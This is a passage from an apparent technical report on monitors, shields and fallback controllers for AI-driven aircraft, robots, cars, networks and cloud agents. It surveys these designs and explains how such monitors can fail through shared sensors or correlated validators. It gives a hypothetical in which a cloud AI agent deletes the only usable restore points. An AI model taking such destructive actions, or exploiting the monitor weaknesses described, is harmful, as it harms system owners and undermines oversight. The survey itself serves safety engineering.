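Other parts of the record may not apply to a network. Pilots rarely need rescuing, but a network might need it much more often, for instance if training rewarded flying close to the terrain. The network might then spend hours near the limit, where small errors in the map or the prediction matter most. A pilot usually gets that close only during a steep dive or a loss of awareness.

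Pilots also contributed to some of the recoveries. In two saves in 2020, the pilots had fainted from high acceleration, and the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. According to Popular Science, both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete it. The Air Force credits the system with saving them, and the system may well have succeeded alone, but because the pilots helped, these saves don't reliably show how it would perform with nobody on board.

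Pilots and networks probably differ most in whether their failures share a cause with the monitor's. A pilot faints because of acceleration, which doesn't disturb the terrain map or the navigation system, so the two failures are nearly independent and multiplying their probabilities is reasonable. A network that flies by the same navigation data and terrain map as its monitor could fail because of errors in them. With c at 1%, the network's accident rate could be far worse than a pilot's, even if both needed rescuing equally often and had identical monitors.

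### NASA's multiple monitors and tests in flight

After the fighter work, NASA adapted the ground-collision avoidance software to small drones and light aircraft, then combined it with other protections. Hook and Skoog call the result the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). It has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings. This work led to the standard ASTM F3269, whose working group set out to describe the EVAA concept.

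Each monitor also reports how serious the consequence would be, and a component called the "moral compass" settles conflicts between monitors by selecting the manoeuvre that avoids the worst consequence. Its rules determine when safety takes priority over the mission, and when human life takes priority over the aircraft. If the pipeline aircraft lost power near a village, for example, such rules could make it crash into a field instead of gliding towards a road where it might land intact.

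EVAA extends the ASTM design in two other ways that are relevant to sensor faults. An integrity manager replaces ASTM's input checks and also monitors the system's own health. A second switch lets the monitors keep working in an emergency, with less certainty, instead of shutting down. These additions could reduce c, the share of demands that the protection cannot detect, but Hook and Skoog report no measurements of the reduction.

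NASA tested EVAA on the HQ-90, a drone that weighs up to 115 pounds and can fly for 12 hours. Skoog describes the research further in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*. In separate NASA tests, Ancel et al. (2024) flew drones with onboard software that assessed risk in flight and could carry out a contingency plan automatically or through a pilot. The software ran independently of the autopilot, which had no certification evidence. These tests are useful evidence about monitors on small aircraft, but the untrusted part was not a learned policy.

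Collins Aerospace and Boeing tested a monitor with a backup in flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a test aircraft on which a neural network planned how to avoid another aircraft while a conventional planner worked out an alternative. The run-time assurance software predicted the other aircraft's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan. It then checked whether each plan kept the two aircraft far enough apart and selected which plan to fly. The tests included various encounter angles, a moving area of bad weather and a deliberately defective network.

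As with the taxiing demonstration, Cofer gives no counts of encounters, missed dangers or needless switches. The tests do show that the whole arrangement can run on a real aircraft, with a backup that has to keep the aircraft flying instead of stopping it. Because the monitor compares complete plans, it can reject one before the two aircraft get close, which gives it more time than the pipeline aircraft's monitor has.

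The team also examined the collision-avoidance network with a verifier and found that, in some head-on encounters at the minimum distance, the network did not turn away from the approaching aircraft. Engineers can use such a counterexample to choose a demanding flight test instead of waiting for a difficult encounter to arise by chance.

Formation flight adds hazards because aircraft must fly close together. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) studied an uncrewed wingman that follows a crewed aircraft using a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with monitors for collisions and airspace boundaries. It looked for unsafe commands within the wingman and in the interactions among the ground station, the lead aircraft and the wingman. A test that injects faults only into the wingman's network would not cover those interactions.

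In the Collins and Boeing tests, the other aircraft broadcast its position by radio through a system called ADS-B, so the monitor didn't have to find it with a camera. In service, the network, the backup planner and the monitor could all miss an aircraft without a working transmitter.

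## Monitor-and-fallback proposals for AI beyond aviation

Researchers have also proposed monitors with fallbacks for robots, cars, telephone networks and software agents. The proposals differ mainly in what an assessor has to trust, which might be a model of the surroundings, a strictly developed checker, a measure of how familiar an input is, a mathematical proof, or a vote among other AI models.

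### Shields computed from a rule

A shield is a monitor that a program generates from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the machine's surroundings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "the drone never enters a building".

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method with a delivery drone on a grid. The example here uses a smaller, hypothetical grid. At each step, the policy commands the drone to move one cell north or east, but a south-west wind may push it diagonally north-east instead. Buildings fill cells A5, B5 and C5, and everything from row D northwards is open. The table lists the moves the finished shield allows.

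| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| C | Either | Either | Either | North only | Building |
| B | Either | Either | North only | Dangerous | Building |
| A | Either | North only | Dangerous | Dangerous | Building |

The program works backwards from the buildings. It marks a cell as dangerous if every command the policy could give might take the drone into a building or a cell already marked. It marks B4 because a move east hits B5 and a gust during a move north carries the drone into C5. A4 is dangerous for the same reason. On the next pass the program marks A3, because a gust can carry the drone from there to B4 whichever way it heads. A third pass marks no new cells, so the search ends.

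The shield then allows a command only if every possible outcome is an unmarked cell. At A2 it blocks a move east, although the drone could not hit anything until two moves later. The unmarked cells are the safe set used in run-time assurance, but the program finds them by search instead of using a braking formula. The search also provides a backup, because every unmarked cell has at least one allowed command.

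Rules can also involve time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened or closed, must stay that way for three seconds. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second and possibly nothing flows out, so opening it can add 6 litres. The shield therefore blocks commands to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always prevents the system from breaking the rule, and that it blocks a command only if some behaviour consistent with the model could lead to a violation.

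Both proofs depend on the model being accurate. They don't cover a broken valve that lets in 3 litres a second, which could take a tank from 93 litres to 102. They also don't cover perception. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a machine out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Assuming the worst possible wind can also make a shield too strict. A probabilistic shield allows a command if the machine could still keep the chance of disaster over a set number of steps below a threshold. Suppose gusts affect 5% of moves. A drone in A3 that heads north reaches B4 5% of the time and would then crash only if a second gust hit it, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A shield with a 1% threshold would let the drone enter A3. In Könighofer and colleagues' simulations, a shield that allowed no risk sent the drone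 the long way round a building, while thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings.

The threshold applies separately to each decision, so the total risk can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which one action carries a 10% chance of disaster and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the action every time, because the machine could still choose the harmless alternative at every later step. A policy that takes the risk all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. An applicant with a target per flight hour would therefore have to add up the risk over the whole flight.

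A policy trained behind a shield can come to depend on it. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' training schemes, the shield replaces an unsafe command and the policy still receives the reward for the safe move that follows, so training does not discourage unsafe commands. The shield then has to stay active in service, where it may have to intervene far more often than a monitor guarding a policy trained to be safe.

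Shields are also hard to review. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that people often find a shield's decisions about as hard to interpret as the learned policy's, because a program generated them. That would be a problem under DO-178C, which requires a reviewer to judge the monitor's low-level requirements. A small separate program could perhaps do much of the checking, since it only has to confirm that every allowed command leads to another allowed state. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but a realistic environment may need far more.

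### The doer/checker pattern in cars

In the doer/checker pattern, a complex program called the doer plans a car's path, and a simpler one called the checker decides whether the car may follow it. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. Engineers may split a grade D requirement between the doer and the checker if the two are sufficiently independent, assigning grade D to the checker and no safety grade to the doer. The checker then has the higher integrity level, as the monitor does in ASTM's architecture.

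Rejecting a path isn't enough on a motorway, because the car still has to go somewhere. It has to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International's classification of driving automation, J3016, describes as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip should not continue. At SAE's Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the car has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. (These levels are unrelated to EASA's.)

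A car that brakes to a stop may still be in danger if it is standing in a live lane. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 5 seconds and 75 metres. Stopping on the hard shoulder is safer, but getting there might take half a minute, and the backup would have to detect lane markings and other traffic throughout. Such a backup is much harder to assure than one that only brakes. Pulling over can also cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

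The pipeline aircraft's nearest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is to circle while its battery lasts.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Unlike shields and checkers, which need someone to define what is dangerous, an unfamiliar-input detector needs only examples of normal operation. It measures how far the current input lies from the training data and triggers the fallback when the distance is too large.

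Suppose the pipeline network's training records have an average height of 120 metres, with a standard deviation of 20. The average vertical speed is 0 with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and the average airspeed is 28 with a standard deviation of 2. One simple measure of distance is

d = √(Σ((xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²),

where xᵢ is the current value of each input, μᵢ its average and σᵢ its standard deviation. If the three inputs vary independently and follow bell curves, 99% of normal readings have a d below about 3.4, so the team sets the threshold there.

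| Situation | d | Detector's response | Actual danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 metres, descending at 4 m/s, airspeed 28 | 5.0 | Fallback | High |
| 250 metres, level, airspeed 28 | 6.5 | Fallback | Almost none |
| 120 metres, level, airspeed 31.1, with the faulty spike in the network | 1.6 | None | The network commands a fast descent |

Only the first response is correct. Height is harmless but rare in the data, and the spike falls among airspeeds that the detector would reasonably classify as normal. At twenty readings a second, the threshold would also produce 720 false alarms an hour, although they would tend to come in clusters. Requiring ten unfamiliar readings in a row would remove many of them but add a half-second delay.

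Calibration can limit a detector's false alarms on inputs that resemble the training data, but it can't establish how often the detector misses a danger on inputs that nobody has collected. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats calibrated thresholds as empirical evidence, not guarantees. It proposes using rising uncertainty to tighten the operating limits, block individual actions or, ultimately, transfer control to the backup. That seems a sensible role for a detector, provided another monitor watches for the dangers engineers can describe.

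### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls for developers of high-risk AI to supply quantitative safety guarantees, because tests can miss serious failures. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

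The pipeline aircraft's monitor has small versions of all three in the equations of a descent, the 50-metre floor and the safe-set proof. As with that proof, it doesn't matter how the developers built the AI. The range of systems that Dalrymple and colleagues hope to cover is new, and includes automated medical research and AI that interacts with people.

They grade possible world models from 0 to 5 by the safety each would give. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is Level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is Level 3, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics is Level 4. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. They grade specifications from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties, such as the 50-metre floor, are Level 3, and a complete statement of everything people might want is Level 7.

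People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, much as the shield handles wind. This guarantee is safe but may be restrictive, because a robot that allows for every possible human movement may hardly be able to move.

They also calculate how doubts about the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system meets the specification. The pipeline aircraft takes 72,000 steps an hour, so with an ε of one in a million, the proof supports a probability of at least 93% for an hour of flight. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, ε would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The aircraft could be much safer than the proof alone can show, because most wrong predictions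 would not cause a crash.

### The gatekeeper and what became of it

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple in charge. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in one application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

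ARIA has since cancelled the selection of a team to develop the programme's machine learning. Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed seemed likely to arrive without a dedicated team. The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It also says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely.

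According to its current web page, ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme now applies its tools mainly to cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22 million. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. ARIA let the existing projects on physical systems finish but dropped a planned second call for such projects. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of adoption, so none of this shows that a gatekeeper would fail. But the cancelled call was probably the programme's best chance to test one on a physical machine. Ammann's list of possible later applications still includes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers would certify as one system, which is essentially the architecture used in aviation.

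### Robots that contain foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Zheng and colleagues regard full verification of such a general-purpose model as "technically remote" and design their system so that safety doesn't depend on that verification.

In this scheme, the foundation model interprets camera images and instructions, and the system converts its output into an explicit list of objects, positions and relations. Planning software uses this list to choose an action, and a monitor checks both the list and the action. If the monitor rejects the action, a verified controller might brake, hover or abort a landing. Engineers can replace the foundation model without repeating all the verification if they show that the new one meets the same written interface requirements.

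The list makes the system easier to check, but it is also the weak point. If the model leaves a pedestrian off the list, the vehicle can hit the pedestrian even if the planner and the monitor both work correctly. Zheng and colleagues want each entry to include its uncertainty and the evidence behind it, and they treat translating images into lists accurately as an open research problem. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no test of the complete arrangement.

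### Networks and cloud servers

Designers of aviation monitors usually assume that a command the monitor has just approved will still be acceptable when it takes effect. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes a mobile phone network in which that assumption fails. One AI controller issues a command to switch off a radio carrier to save energy, and the monitor approves it because traffic is low. Before the command takes effect, a second controller predicts a surge in traffic that needs the same carrier.

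Belter and Głąbowski attach to each decision the assumptions that justified it, and a monitor rechecks the decision whenever an assumption changes. The monitor might reduce a carrier's power instead of switching it off, or delay or reject the command. If the carrier is already off, the monitor can switch it back on. Some of these control loops run on a timescale of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, so the checks have to be quick. The design is untested. The problem it addresses could also affect several drones sharing a valley, where an approved escape path may become unsafe when another drone turns.

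*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses AI agents that administer cloud servers. In one example, an agent has to free space on a backup disk that is 95% full. It misunderstands a folder named "active" and deletes the only usable restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to give it, so the usual access controls allow it.

The proposed remedy is a panel of AI validators that can read the system but not change it. A separate gate carries out a change only if enough validators approve, and some validators have a veto. In tests based on 500 scenarios, the panel reduced the rate of unsafe approvals from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3%. The median delay was 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. That would be too slow for the phone network's fast loops and much too slow for a height controller.

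The panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose two validators each wrongly approve a share p of unsafe changes, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Both approve an unsafe change with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each validator errs 18.5% of the time, the chance that two both err is 3.4% if their errors are independent, 11% if the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 18.5% if they always err together. He and Yu therefore require validators from different model families. They also excluded ambiguous scenarios from the safety results, which probably makes the panel look better than it would in practice. The folder named "active" caused trouble because its name was ambiguous.

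### Four conditions for a monitor and a backup

Aviation's architectures depend on four conditions, which also help explain why the idea transfers well to some machines and badly to others:

1. Engineers can state the danger in terms of quantities they can measure.
2. A model predicts the danger soon enough for the backup to act.
3. A simple backup can reach a safe state and hold it.
4. The monitor and the policy fail independently.

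| Design | Measurable danger | Early prediction | Simple backup | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground-collision system | Height above terrain | Simulated escape path | Roll level and pull up | Good with a pilot; weaker with a network that uses the same map |
| Shield | Required for the rule | As good as the model | The search finds one if it exists | Only with separate sensors |
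| Doer/checker | Good for collisions | Usually seconds ahead | Stopping, with some risk left | Required, but shared sensors can defeat it |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Not used | None | Has to come from elsewhere | Weak, because it reads the same inputs |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Required for the specification | Required for the world model | Optional | Depends on how developers build the model |
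| Phone-network monitor | Traffic and capacity | Only for listed assumptions | Delay, reject or reverse | Weak if controllers share faulty data |
| Validator panel | Mostly a matter of judgement | Validators' opinion | Leave the system unchanged | Depends on the validators' correlation |

Designers can too easily assume that the third condition holds without checking it. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to verify in advance that a shield can produce a safe action whatever state the machine is in.

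### A drone, a legged robot and a software agent

For collisions with the ground, the pipeline drone meets the first three conditions, and it meets the fourth if the monitor has its own source of height information. For unlit wires that only a camera can detect, the drone may not meet the first and fourth conditions.

A two-legged household robot could run an onboard vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken instruction into movements. A monitor is well suited to keeping the robot balanced. In a standard simplified model of walking, a robot with its centre of mass at height h can come to rest from speed v by placing a foot a distance v√(h/g) ahead, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.8 metres, the distance is about 0.29 metres for each metre per second of speed. A robot that can step 0.5 metres ahead can therefore recover from speeds up to about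 1.75 metres per second, and a monitor can enforce that limit.

The prediction has to be fast, because in the same model an uncorrected lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds. The monitor and the balance controller can't wait for a large AI model that produces a new output every half-second. They can use joint sensors and accelerometers instead of the cameras, which makes their failures largely independent of the AI model's. The backup is more difficult, because cutting the power to a two-legged robot makes it fall, possibly onto somebody, and a four-legged robot could lie down, but not on a staircase.

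The household task is much harder to monitor than the robot's balance. Told to put a pan of hot oil somewhere safe, the robot might set it at the edge of a table, within a child's reach, while keeping every joint within its limits. To detect the danger, the monitor would have to recognise the oil, the child and the likely accident, which would probably require another learned model using the same cameras. Putting the pan down is normally a good backup action, but here it creates the danger. For this hazard the robot fails the first and fourth conditions, and perhaps all four.

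A software agent has almost the opposite profile. Its backup is often simple, because a gate can hold a command for four seconds without crashing the server. Leaving everything unchanged is not always safe, since a database may stop when its disk fills, but there is usually time to call a person or try something else. The main difficulty is specifying the danger. A monitor can easily detect a deletion, but not whether the files are the last usable restore points.

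Engineers can partly avoid that difficulty by making actions reversible. If every deletion moved the files to locked storage for thirty days, the restore points would survive even though no monitor had recognised their importance. The rule would also be independent of the language model's mistakes. The locked storage would have to be elsewhere, since the agent was trying to free space on a full disk, and the rule would not stop an agent from sending confidential files to a stranger.

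### Open-ended tasks

The hot oil illustrates the critics' case against extending these designs to general-purpose AI. They argue that the world is too complex to model accurately enough and that nobody can write down everything an AI should avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of the second point, agreeing that specifications get harder to write as tasks become more open-ended. They give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

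Better prediction alone will not answer the first point. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that a world model's safety cannot be inferred from its predictive accuracy, because errors in observation, memory, planning or control can each lead to an unsafe decision. For example, a model could predict 99.9% of a robot's steps correctly but make most of its errors on stairs, where a misstep could cause a dangerous fall.

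Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The last reply is fair, as it was for proofs about the pipeline network, but some assumptions are much easier to check than others. A fleet trial relies on future flights resembling past ones, and operators can monitor whether they do, whereas a proof about a household may depend on thousands of separate statements about people and objects.

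The reply about dangerous plans is weaker, because knowledge that is good enough for planning may be inadequate for verification. A planner needs only one course of action that works and can correct mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to cover every course of events that the specification concerns. Nobody can audit the knowledge if it exists only in a network's weights.

Proponents hope that AI will help close this gap. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. Earlier work has measured the error introduced by such simplifications, which could supply the ε in the calculation above. AI can also draft specifications and proofs. But a proof checker can't determine whether a specification expresses what people wanted, so Ammann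 expects human auditors to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions.

Zheng and colleagues' answer is more practical, since they would deploy systems that engineers can show are safe without verifying the whole model. The critics are right that nobody can yet specify good behaviour in a kitchen, but a regulator could still require proof that a kitchen robot keeps its balance, moves slowly near people and limits the force of its hands. Those limits might be nearly enough for a robot that carries boxes through an empty warehouse, but they would not stop a kitchen robot from leaving hot oil beside a child.
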